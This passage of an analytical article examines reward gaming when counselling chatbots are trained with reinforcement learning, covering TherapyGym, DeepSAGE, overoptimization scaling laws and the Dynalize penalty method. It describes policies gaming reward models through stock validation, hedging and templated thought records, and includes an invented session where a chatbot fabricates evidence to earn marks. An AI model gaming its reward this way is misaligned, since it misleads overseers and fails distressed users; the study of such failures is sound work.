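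Leaving out the items on which experts disagree removed the two that most directly measure how well the therapist carried out the central work of CBT. The choice is defensible, because a policy may learn little from a noisy reward, but the case for dropping guided discovery is weaker than its alpha of 0.23 suggests. The clinicians' rankings of sessions on that item correlated at 0.54, higher than for understanding, interpersonal effectiveness or strategy, which were all kept. They apparently disagreed more about how many points a session deserved than about which sessions were better, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking. Interpersonal effectiveness was also kept although its alpha fell from 0.51 in February to 0.37 in the March version. Each figure is based on only about 23 sessions, so small differences around the cut-off mean little.

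Keeping the guided-discovery item doesn't help if the judge gives nearly everyone a good mark. *CCD-CBT* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, and all six counselling models scored between 3.92 and 4.74 on that item. It also filtered its synthetic training sessions, partly by requiring an average CTRS mark of at least 4, and kept 98% of them. The later *DMT-CBT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rejected any session with a mark of 3 or lower on any item, which removed only 3.89%. When two licensed experts checked the quality criteria on 100 of those sessions, their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.46, where 1 is perfect). Marks this high and close together provide little training signal for improving how a policy questions clients.

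### A session that earns marks without testing the belief

The following replies show how a chatbot could exploit the nine-item reward with the client who stumbled in her review. The session is invented.

| Reply | What the chatbot writes | Items it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Let's focus today on the thought that your boss finds you useless. We'll examine it and then plan some practice. Does that work for you?" | Agenda, collaboration |
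| 2 | "What evidence supports the thought? What evidence goes against it? What would you tell a friend?" | Focusing, strategy |
| 3 | "Situation: a stumble in your review. Thought: my boss thinks I'm useless. Feeling: shame. For: one weak answer. Against: your earlier reviews went well. Balanced thought: one mistake doesn't define me." | Focusing, strategy |
| 4 | "How does that balanced thought sit with you? Does the exercise make sense?" | Feedback, pacing |
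| 5 | "This week, spend ten minutes each evening on a record like this one. Would you be willing to try?" | Homework, collaboration |

After the chatbot's second reply, the user writes that her boss looked annoyed and that she can't think of any evidence against her thought. The annoyed look is the most useful detail she gives all session, because it can have many causes. The chatbot ignores it and completes the thought record for her, making up evidence about earlier reviews. Its balanced thought is that a mistake doesn't define her, but her boss could still think she's useless even if that's true. When she replies "I guess so" to the chatbot's fourth message, it moves on to homework that repeats the same form.

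In a second invented session, the chatbot never announces an agenda or sets homework. It spends all five replies on the boss's annoyed look, asking when it appeared, what he did next and how he had looked earlier in the meeting. The user remembers that he was frowning at his phone before she spoke, and she concludes that she doesn't know what he thought of her answer. The marks below are illustrative and were assigned by hand, guided by the scale's descriptions.

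| Item | Filled-in record | Questions about the look |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 4 | 0 |
| Feedback | 4 | 2 |
| Understanding | 3 | 5 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 4 | 5 |
| Collaboration | 3 | 4 |
| Pacing | 4 | 4 |
| Focusing | 4 | 5 |
| Strategy for change | 4 | 4 |
| Homework | 4 | 0 |
| **Average of these nine, from 0 to 1** | **0.63** | **0.54** |
| Guided discovery | 1 | 5 |
| Application of CBT techniques | 2 | 5 |
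| **Average of all eleven, from 0 to 1** | **0.56** | **0.59** |

The templated session, with its filled-in record, scores higher when nine items are counted, but the questioning session scores higher when all eleven are counted. If both were in the same GRPO group, the nine-item reward would therefore favour the templated session. A stricter judge could reverse this by giving that session lower scores for collaboration and strategy. The questioning session is not ideal CBT either, and a policy that kept its questions but added a short agenda and a suitable task would deserve a higher score. Adding such structure is gaming only when it replaces examining the belief.

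### What training did in TherapyGym

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with instructions to act as a professional CBT therapist and be "colloquial and concise". Another small model, Gemma3-4B, played the patients. Each patient profile contains a history, core beliefs, coping strategies and a current situation with its automatic thoughts. In one example, a man building a website thinks he's stuck and that the project may not be worth continuing. Gemma3-4B was instructed to reply hesitantly, in one to three sentences, and to reveal deeper concerns gradually.

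The policy held four sessions with each patient. All replies in a session share one score, so one good question that raises the score could also reinforce a canned agenda in the same session.

In the February preprint, clinicians who didn't know which model they were rating gave the untrained model an average of 0.10 on the nine skills and the trained model 0.60. The judge's average rose from 0.16 to 0.59. The March version revises the clinicians' figures to 0.15 and 0.57 and leaves the judge's unchanged. Scaled up to 11 items, an average of 0.57 to 0.60 would come to 38 to 40 points, around the threshold for therapists in trials. But this assumes that the trained model would do as well on the two missing items, and the preprint doesn't report its scores on those.

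In February's clinician ratings, scores rose from 0.04 to 0.67 for focusing on key thoughts and from 0.04 to 0.65 for feedback. Interpersonal effectiveness, already the untrained model's best skill, rose from 0.37 to 0.72. Homework improved least, from 0.00 to 0.27. A policy that had only learned to recite the most visible elements would probably have scored higher on homework.

This is the strongest evidence that adherence rewards can help. Clinicians' ratings improved about as much as the judge's, which would be unlikely if the policy had mainly learned to exploit the judge's quirks. A fuller prompt might have produced some of the gain without training, since the untrained model's instructions didn't mention agendas, feedback or homework. The larger DeepSeek R1, with no extra training, averaged 0.83 across all 11 items in a separate test with the same kind of judge. The method helped a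 smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, less, raising the judge's score only from 0.09 to 0.29.

Safety also improved. The average violation rate that clinicians found across the four categories fell from 0.38 to 0.20, though they still found that the trained model failed to address a crisis in 20% of sessions and serious impairment in 40%. The judge's rate fell further, to 0.13. This may be a small sign that the policy learned to meet the judge's standard of safety better than the clinicians', but the gap could easily be chance, because the individual rates are all multiples of 10% and so may come from as few as ten sessions.

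The run without the safety penalty shows what the skill marks alone encouraged. The judge supplied all the figures below.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained with penalty | Trained without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Agenda | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Understanding | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Failed to address a crisis | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Failed to address serious impairment | 80% | 30% | 70% |
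| Failed to address abuse | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Average violation rate, all four categories | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

Without the penalty, skill marks more than tripled while safety stayed about as poor as before training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy may "game" the skill reward. The run meets the weaker form of the working definition of gaming, in which the score rises but a quality outside the reward does not improve. A more ordinary explanation is that the reward did not train the model to respond to a crisis. In ten sessions, the change from 0.38 to 0.43 would amount to two more violations, too few to show that training for CBT marks makes a model more dangerous.

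The score for understanding is more worrying. It was highest, at 0.87, in the run where the judge found that the model had failed to address a crisis in 70% of sessions. A counsellor who so often missed that clients were in danger seems unlikely to deserve near-perfect marks for grasping their inner reality. Some of the reported failures may be false alarms. The February preprint reports 99% accuracy for the safety flags, but the March version reports a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.55, which together imply many false alarms.

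### What the clinicians' ratings could not reveal

The clinicians rated blind on the CTRS, the same scale the reward used, so their ratings can show that the judge misapplied the scale but not that its items reward the wrong thing. If the scale gives too much credit for announcing an agenda, clinicians who follow it will too. Nobody measured whether a patient's belief weakened, which would have been a more independent test.

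The patients were also simulated. An annotator matched all 40 test conversations to the right profile out of ten. This shows that the simulated patients stayed in character, but not that they behaved like real people. The tests also didn't include a patient returning a week later without having done the homework.

Huang and colleagues didn't measure formulaic style separately, and ratings of single sessions can't show how often an opening recurs across sessions. In their published examples, the trained model says "Let's slow down" to a patient whose project failed, to another struggling to finish a PhD, and, on the project page, to a third who is frightened of getting hurt again. They chose these excerpts to illustrate skills such as pacing, so the excerpts don't show how often the model uses the phrase overall. Counting repeated openings and the number of questions per reply across all sessions,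 before and after training, would be an easy way to check whether training made the replies more formulaic.

Two full sessions with the trained model in the February preprint show how much quality can vary under the same reward. In one, the model asks the patient whose project failed to describe a moment when he thought "This has to be perfect" and what happened next. Its next questions lead him to say that he felt others were judging him as incapable. This is close to guided discovery, an item the reward didn't include.

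In the other session, a patient describes fears about intimacy. The model offers to "break this down and offer some perspective and support". The paper labels this as setting an agenda and asking what the patient wants, although the sentence contains no question. The model later tells the patient, "You're describing a pattern of catastrophizing", and proposes separating fear from fact. It never asks what the patient expects to happen or what has happened before. It ends by suggesting that the patient write one observation a day in a journal, which the paper labels as concrete homework. Like the filled-in record, the session has most of the visible parts of CBT but never tests the belief.

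### DeepSAGE and the incentive to hurry

A developer can also reward progress through a session plan. *DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) divides a first CBT session into eleven stages, from a greeting and an agenda, through an explanation of how thoughts affect feelings, to a summary, homework and feedback. For each message, the trained policy chooses one of seven intentions, such as giving support, clarifying or identifying unhelpful thoughts, and an off-the-shelf language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the text.

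After each client reply, a program scores how well the reply matches a written description of the stage's goal. The session moves on when the score reaches 0.8 or when the stage hits its limit of two to ten turns. The policy's reward at turn t is:

R_t = α · Rel_t + (1 − α) · SDC_t − λ · T_t

Relevance, Rel_t, is the probability that the client's message implies the counsellor's reply plus the probability that the reply implies the stage goal. Self-disclosure, SDC_t, is a count of the client's first-person pronouns and mentions of things like family and work, scaled from 0 to 1. T_t is the number of turns spent in the stage so far, so the last term penalizes spending more turns in a stage. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.5 and λ to 0.001.

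A heavy turn penalty would reward the policy for rushing. Suppose a typical turn receives 0.6 for relevance and self-disclosure, and λ is 0.1. From the seventh turn in a stage, the penalty for each further turn exceeds its reward. The policy would then do best to choose intentions that quickly get the client to say whatever completes the stage. For example, it could lead the therapist to ask, "So you felt ashamed because you thought your boss finds you useless?" If the client says yes, that links the thought to the feeling, and the session can move on without examining the thought.

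At the actual setting, the penalty for the tenth turn in a stage is only 0.01, so it should hardly affect behaviour. The formula may even favour staying longer, since almost every extra turn adds some reward, unless training heavily discounts later rewards. These are inferences from the formula, and Zhang and colleagues report no such exploit. Their policy did finish sooner than one that picked intentions at random (46 counsellor messages against 51 with simulated anxious clients), and it met the stage goals better. The relevance term, which rewards replies that aim at the stage's goal, probably explains this more than the penalty does.

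Other parts of the reward look easier to exploit. The first half of the relevance score favours restating what the client said, because a client's message often implies a paraphrase of itself but rarely implies a question. The self-disclosure score is also high when a client writes "I always ruin everything, I'm useless at my job", whether or not the conversation is helping her.

Six experts reviewed 18 DeepSAGE conversations and found most realistic. They also noted that some relied too heavily on questions, repeated generic validation, or moved to solutions before reflecting enough of the client's feelings. A poor reward could cause similar problems, but Zhang and colleagues don't attribute these to the reward. GPT-4o-mini wrote every message and training never changed it, so its existing tendencies are at least as likely a cause.

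## Why optimization settles on stock phrases and safe moves

Training against a scorer that rates most replies correctly can still produce formulaic counselling. If the scorer slightly favours a phrase that fits any client, the policy can receive that small advantage thousands of times in one training run.

### How one reply's lead becomes a habit

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the client who stumbled in her review. The scores below are invented.

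| Reply | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "You could ask your boss for feedback." | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| "What did your boss say or do after that answer?" | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| "Stumbling like that feels rotten. What did your boss say or do after that answer?" | 0.5 | 0 |
| "That sounds really hard, and your feelings are completely valid. What did your boss say or do after that answer?" | 0.9 | +0.4 |

The advantages here are the scores minus the group's mean of 0.5. Dividing them by the standard deviation would change their size but not their signs or order.

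The second and fourth replies ask the same question, so the fourth scores higher only because of its stock opener. The update still applies +0.4 to every word of the fourth reply. Across the group, the question receives −0.1, 0 and +0.4, while the opener receives only +0.4. The third reply's opening, which refers to the stumble, gets no reinforcement.

One update barely changes the policy. But suppose 10% of its replies use the stock opener before training, and each update raises the odds of using it by 5%. The opener then appears in 56% of replies after 50 updates, 94% after 100 and over 99.9% after 200, the length of the run by Baldo and colleagues. A constant rate is a simplification, because the opener gives less of an advantage once most replies in a group have it. When every reply has it, the opener no longer affects the advantages, so training doesn't discourage it. The updates then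 reinforce other features that raise the score and still vary between replies, which might include a second validating sentence.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but their mathematics applies to any habit. Ideal training with a penalty for straying from the starting model would produce this policy:

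π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

π₀ is the starting model, r the score, and β the strength of optimization. A reply that scores 0.5 higher than another gains on it by a factor of 1.65 when β is 1 and by a factor of 148 when β is 10. For a habit that a reply either shows or doesn't, the change in its frequency is

Δ = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the fraction of the starting model's replies that show the habit, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over replies with and without it, and Z is the average over all replies. If p is zero, the optimized model never shows the habit either. Optimization therefore amplifies what the model already does, and chat models already validate users often.

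The formula also shows that a short trial run can mislead. Suppose replies that question the client's belief all score 0.6, while replies that agree with it usually score 0.4 but score 1.0 one time in ten. Agreement scores worse on average, so light optimization makes it rarer. At a β of 10, the few top-scoring replies dominate the average of e^(βr), and agreement becomes more common than before training. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. It is therefore well established that optimization can amplify sycophancy, and the same mathematics should apply to validating openers if the scorer favours them.

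### Why a scorer might favour the opener

Attentive counsellors tend both to acknowledge a client's distress and to ask a good question. When annotators prefer such replies because of the question, the reward model also learns to associate the acknowledgement with a good reply. The policy can then raise its reward by acknowledging distress without attending to what the client said.

There is good evidence that scorers for general chat rely on surface features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting, flattery or vagueness, and compared scorers' choices with people's. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The reward models' training data partly explained some of this. For example, when only one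 of two answers was formatted as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. LLM judges preferred the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people, although the reward models were close to people on flattery. The flattery test used opinions on subjects such as modern art, not messages from people in distress, so it remains a conjecture that counselling scorers favour stock validation in the same way.

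Familiarity may also lead LLM judges to favor stock phrases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that LLM judges' apparent preference for their own writing is a preference for text they can easily predict. A stock phrase like "Your feelings are completely valid" is very predictable.

A scorer that receives one conversation at a time also can't penalize repetition across clients. The same opener earns full credit with the first client and the ten-thousandth. Comparing replies within a GRPO group doesn't help, because they all answer the same message. How much this reduces variety in counselling is unknown, but the loss can be large in other domains. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, 40–79% of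 the questions in a standard truthfulness test drew answers that all meant much the same thing.

Generic replies are also rarely wrong for anyone. Given the policy's input, the client with the review could be ashamed, angry or afraid of losing her job. Suppose "You must feel ashamed" scores 0.9 if it is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, while "That sounds really hard" always scores 0.65. The guess has the higher expected score only if it is right more than about 58% of the time. A counsellor would ask her how she feels, but a scorer that grades single replies gives that question no credit for the better replies her answer would allow later.

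Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague answers are favoured for a similar reason, because annotators penalize them less when they are harder to prove wrong. In their tests on questions about language-processing research, automated scorers favoured vague answers far more than people did, but the team did not test this explanation. It may apply less to counselling, where some raters dislike generic replies.

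Hedging lets the policy guess with a smaller penalty for being wrong. If "I could be wrong, but I wonder whether you feel ashamed" scores 0.9 when right and 0.6 when wrong, then at even odds it averages 0.75, against 0.65 for the generic reply and 0.60 for the plain guess. The policy would learn to hedge every observation, including safe ones, because the hedge never lowers the score. Deducting 0.2 for hedging would lower the average to 0.55 and remove the incentive. This explanation is also a conjecture. Baldo and colleagues found hedged observations during their counselling run, but that doesn't show which property of the reward encouraged them.

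### When replies leave the scorer's training data

A reward model learns from a limited range of replies. If counsellors in its training data asked at most one question per reply, and annotators preferred the replies with a question, the model may learn to score replies higher the more questions they contain, even though the data has no examples with four. If replies with four questions score well, optimization moves the policy towards them, whether or not they are good replies.

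Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic account of what follows. They worked with GPT-3-era models and used a large reward model in place of human annotators, because human labels cost too much to collect throughout training. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, then optimized policies against the proxies and recorded both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, true quality followed this curve:

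R(d) = d(a − b · log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of replies has moved from the starting model's. The constants a and b depend on the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, for example, true quality peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and returns to its starting level at about 7.4. A larger proxy lowered b, which delayed the fall. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve true quality at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

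Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall. They attribute the fall mainly to replies outside the proxy's training data, but they did not isolate that cause.

The amount of preference data limits how far optimization can usefully go. In a similar test with newer models, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

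√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Developers of counselling models often depend on small sets of expensive clinical labels, and this result suggests that they should stop training early. It comes from choosing among replies by an unchanged model, with another reward model as the standard, so it gives no exact stopping point for a counselling run.

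### How well reward models rank CBT replies

A scorer that reliably recognized good counselling would leave less room for stock phrases and safe moves. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 scorers on CBT, including reward models and LLM judges. Its 118 cases, each with six sessions, came from the American Psychological Association's website, CBT textbooks and a synthetic dataset. Each of the 13,893 test items contains a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest exchanges.

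The preferred reply is what the counsellor in the case wrote or said. Language models wrote the rejected replies, under instructions to include a subtle version of one of 21 negative experiences that therapy clients report, such as a therapist who doesn't listen. Half of the items pair the counsellor's reply with one rejected reply, and in the other half the scorer has to rank it above four. Three licensed CBT practitioners checked 200 of the pairs and picked the intended reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

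| Scorer | Type | Correct against one | Correct against four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | LLM judge | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge | 83.7% | 62.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 73.1% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | LLM judge | 65.1% | 40.0% |
| Random guessing | | 50% | 20% |

The best reward model preferred the subtly harmful reply in about one pair in seven. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% on pairs to 67% when the better reply had to beat four rivals. Much of that drop is expected, because a scorer that is right 86.5% of the time would choose correctly in all four of four independent comparisons only 56% of the time. By that measure, 67% is better than its accuracy on pairs would suggest. Zhou and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that scorers struggle when several flawed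 replies compete. The lower figures still matter for GRPO, which always compares several replies.

Six of the better scorers did worst on setting the agenda, defining goals and reviewing the week, at around 65%. They were also worse at detecting an unhelpful effect on the client, such as a loss of hope, than open misbehaviour, such as judging the client. A policy trained on these scorers would therefore get clearer feedback on how it sounds than on whether it helps.

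The benchmark's percentages are hard to interpret because the preferred and rejected replies come from different sources. A scorer could do well by recognizing the style of a textbook counsellor, or badly by favoring polished chatbot prose. The benchmark also doesn't compare harmless stock replies with specific ones, which is the comparison that matters most for drift. Most of the scorers were small or already dated when the benchmark appeared, and current frontier models may do better.

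### What clinicians' disagreement does to a reward

The practitioners in Zhou and colleagues' check agreed because one reply in each pair had a deliberate flaw. Ordinary chatbot replies are harder to grade. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and anxiety. The psychiatrists trained together on a rubric for 90 minutes, then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

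Jafari and colleagues measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the replies. The correlation was 0.295 for active listening, 0.204 for empathy and only 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the reply acknowledges a chatbot's limits). Researchers usually regard anything under 0.40 as poor. Raters disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where a bad reply could do the most harm.

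Interviews explained much of the disagreement. One psychiatrist looked first for direct harm and was lenient on the rest. Another cared most about whether the reply would lead someone to seek help, and warned that a safe reply can be "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The third gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI, not a professional. That psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that the first psychiatrist gave a 4.

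Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences are a matter of principle and that further calibration wouldn't remove them, but three raters are too few to establish that. The low correlations also exaggerate the problem for preference training. They fall when one rater is stricter than another, even if both rank the replies in the same order. They also fall when the replies are similar in quality, as replies from four capable models may well be. But a policy's replies to the same client are often similar too, so GRPO may depend on the kind of distinction that experts find hardest to agree on.

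If the disagreement were random, it would weaken the reward without reversing it. Gao and colleagues treat the score as true quality X plus independent noise Z. When both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected quality of a reply that scores s is

E[X | score = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If only 20% of the variation in scores reflects quality, as with a single psychiatrist's empathy ratings, a reply that scores one point above the mean is expected to be only 0.2 points better than the mean. Optimization would still improve quality, but more slowly than it raises the score. A reward model also averages over many labels, which removes some of the noise. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on data in which a third of the labels differed from the noise-free ones, and gains still grew with more data in much the same way.

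Consistent disagreement is worse, because a reward model can learn it. If most of the labels came from the third psychiatrist, the reward model could learn to score replies with an AI disclaimer higher, and the policy would add one to every message. Averaging that psychiatrist's ratings with the others' would shrink the bonus, but optimization can amplify even a small bonus.

Working conditions can also bias annotators who are unsure which reply is better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and that people forced to choose will answer even when they have no preference. An annotator who can't tell which of two questions would help the client more may well pick the one that sounds warmer.

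Random labeling errors can even favor the stock opener. Suppose a good question should have a three-point lead in a Bradley-Terry model, enough to win 95% of comparisons. If annotators find questions hard to judge and a third of their labels flip at random, the question wins only 65% of the time, and its learned lead shrinks to about 0.6 points. Warmth is easier to recognize, so labels based on it should contain fewer errors. An opener that should have a one-point lead could keep nearly all of it and end up scoring higher than the question.

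## A counselling model trained on psychologists' preferences

Clinicians often disagree, but a developer who wants a chatbot to counsel well has few better judges to learn from. In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues reported training a policy with a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' annotations to predict which reply a psychologist would prefer, for whatever reason. The policy gamed this reward model even though it was not an empathy classifier or a CBT scale. An empathy or CBT reward might also encourage many of the habits the policy picked up.

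### The run and its result

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. It trained for 200 steps on 10,000 samples of real, anonymized conversations, writing the counsellor's next reply for each one. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 preference samples and chose the preferred reply in 78.5% of its test pairs.

As an independent measure, the team used the *MindEval* benchmark, which Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) designed with clinical psychologists. At intervals during training, the policy held ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients. GLM 5.2, a general language model, played the patients and scored each conversation on the benchmark's five axes.

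The reward-model score rose throughout the run. The MindEval score rose at first, reaching 3.69 at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last 50 steps. This divergence meets the strict definition of reward gaming. Luck probably raised the best checkpoint's score a little, so the real decline may be slightly smaller than 0.30.

| MindEval axis | Best checkpoint | End of training | Change |
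|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | −0.12 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | −0.15 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | −0.23 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | 3.76 | 3.51 | −0.25 |
| AI-specific communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | −0.77 |
| **Average** | **3.69** | **3.39** | **−0.30** |

Half of the total decline came from the last axis, which covers faults typical of chatbots. Under its guidelines, the judge should mark down repeated phrases, templated replies, shallow validation and excessive hedging. Clinical accuracy fell least. According to the judge's scores, the policy became much more formulaic and somewhat worse at adapting to the patient, but its clinical knowledge barely changed.

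Baldo and colleagues ran checkpoints of the policy on 1,000 conversations it had not trained on, and the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The starting model rarely began replies this way and the run had no other reward, so the growth is good evidence that the reward model encouraged this opening. A more direct test would delete "Okay" from a set of replies and score them again, but the team doesn't report one.

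### The habits that spread

In a parallel run, the team had a language model list 20 undesirable behaviours that the reward model seemed to favour, then checked the replies of the policy trained on the reward model alone for them. Over 90% of its final replies showed at least one of the behaviours, and the average reply showed more than four. That average had almost tripled during training, so the starting model must have shown about one and a half per reply.

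The team made similar lists in two later runs, one trained on longer exchanges and one using a retrained reward model. The table sorts examples from all three lists under the four drifts.

| Drift | Main run | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Formulaic validation | Filler openers ("Nice."), long restatements, promises that an exercise is "not another thing to do" | Inflated praise ("wonderful", "exactly the right instinct"), stock thanks ("Thanks for being honest about that") |
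| Rote question lists | Two or more questions at once, menus ("either we can X, or if you'd rather, we could Y") | Either/or questions ("is it more that X, or is it that Y?") |
| Templated thought records | Detailed instructions on which body part to focus on and what to notice | Numbered protocols ("1. We pick", "2. We collect") |
| Hedging | "tell me if this misses the mark", "if you're up for it" | "not to challenge you", "just to name what I'm picking up" |

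The match is close for validation and hedging. It is looser for questions, because the lists describe too many questions and ready-made answers, but not stock CBT questions such as "What evidence do you have?" The nearest behaviour to thought records is the numbered protocol, which, according to the list, turns a conversation into a "structured worksheet". Neither that list nor the later ones mention filled-in records. This reward model may not have scored replies higher for including thought records, whereas a CTRS reward would. The run therefore supports the prediction about worksheet-like replies only indirectly.

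Five of the 20 behaviours in the main run involve explanations the client didn't ask for, such as how an exercise "trains your attention", and don't fit any of the four drifts. The 20 also include strings of dashes, comments on where the conversation is going, and shifts to future plans when the client is talking about the present.

### A client who said three words

Baldo and colleagues print four pairs of replies from the end of training. In each pair, the policy trained on the reward model alone and the policy trained with their remedy respond to the same conversation. In one conversation, a client has been trying to stay calm about another person's chewing, talking and phone use. The counsellor asks whether the client managed to pause when the irritation built up or whether it took over, and the client answers, "Kinda took over".

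The policy trained on the reward model alone replies with about 200 words. It starts with "Okay — so here's what I'm hearing" and spends a paragraph restating what the client noticed during the week. It reassures the client that losing control is "totally human". Then it brings up a family brunch that morning, asks for one small thing the client could try, and gives three bulleted suggestions, including "Pause 3 seconds before reacting".

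Most of these sentences would be reasonable in some reply, but the first suggestion is to pause, which the client has just said didn't work. The reply also doesn't ask what "took over" means. The client may have shouted, left the room or fallen silent, and each would call for a different plan. Because the reply supplies both the summary and the solutions, the client only has to pick a solution.

The other policy's reply is about 30 words long. After "Got it", it asks what happened when the irritation took over and what the client did, said or felt. The client's answer would give the counsellor the details that CBT works with. But the reply ignores the brunch, and a psychologist might prefer a rough plan if the client is about to face the same person again. The reward model may have learned to reward concrete suggestions from such preferences, and the policy then overdid them.

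In another pair, a client says that they met their wife after her dentist's appointment and had ice cream. The policy trained on the reward model alone generates a question about what she was like "on that first date", as if the couple had never met before, while the other policy correctly interprets this as meeting up. The team chose these examples, so they illustrate the decline on the assessment axis but not how often such mistakes occur.

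### How Dynalize adds penalties during training

The remedy, which Baldo and colleagues call Dynalize, keeps the psychologists' reward model and subtracts points for bad habits as they appear.

1. Every five training steps, a program samples 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 groups. It labels each reply by whether the reward model scored it above or below its group's average.
2. GLM 5.2 reads the sample and looks for faults in the higher-scoring replies. It ignores faults in the lower-scoring ones, since the reward model already discourages those. It describes each fault as a rule that a judge can check on a single reply.
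3. The program rejects a proposed penalty unless the fault appears in at least two groups. GLM 5.2's instructions also tell it to return an empty list rather than penalize real quality. Another language-model check removes proposals that overlap with active penalties, and at most one new penalty joins the list.
4. A smaller and faster model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every reply in training against all active penalties.
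5. The program retires a penalty once the sampled replies no longer trigger it. If the habit returns, GLM 5.2 can propose the penalty again.

The search for new penalties runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it. At step t, the reward for reply y to conversation x is:

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · Σ_{j∈B_t} h_j(x, y)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, B_t is the list of active penalties, and h_j is 1 if the judge finds behaviour j in the reply and 0 otherwise. The team set λ, the amount each penalty deducts, to 0.5. In a Bradley-Terry model, if one reply scores 0.5 higher than another, a psychologist should prefer it 62% of the time, so one penalty can reverse a modest preference.

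As an example with invented scores, suppose the policy writes two replies to the client with the review. The first starts with "Okay", restates her message in four sentences and asks three questions. It scores 1.4 on the reward model, but three penalties reduce its total to −0.1. The second asks only what her boss did after the answer, and it scores 0.9 with no penalties. The penalties therefore make the update favour the second reply instead of the first.

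Penalties work best before a habit becomes universal, because if all 16 replies in a group start with "Okay", they all lose half a point and their advantages don't change. In the Dynalize run, "Okay" at first spread just as it had under the reward model alone. The penalties reversed this only after one of them explicitly covered such openers. This was probably the penalty for filler phrases, which was added at step 47 and lists "Okay, so" as an example. Some replies in each group presumably still began differently at that point, so the update could reinforce them.

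With Dynalize, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 over the last 50 steps, 0.45 above the run without penalties. It still fell to 3.80 at the final step, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not fully stop it. The average reply showed fewer than two of the listed behaviours. Several of the rarer ones disappeared within a few steps, but the most common never disappeared completely.

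The Dynalize policy avoided most of the unwanted behaviours with only a small drop in reward. Near the end of training, the average reward was 0.92 for the Dynalize policy and 1.00 for the policy trained without penalties. If those figures are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the reward model predicts that a psychologist would choose the second policy's reply only about 52% of the time.

The original run's best checkpoint is a stricter comparison, because stopping there also avoids most of the decline. Dynalize's final average is 0.15 higher than that checkpoint's. AI-specific communication improves most, by 0.37, while clinical accuracy improves by only 0.07 and the therapeutic alliance by 0.03. Early stopping would therefore have kept most of the clinical benefit, although a developer needs a trustworthy outside measure to know when to stop. Dynalize doesn't use MindEval during training, so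 it is more useful when such a measure is unavailable or expensive.

Adding penalties as a policy discovers loopholes predates Dynalize. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, credits *DR Tulu* (2025) with continually writing negative rules against the reward hacking it detected. *DR Tulu* trained a model for long research questions and based the reward on evolving rubrics, whereas Dynalize uses its rules only to correct a preference model.

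### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

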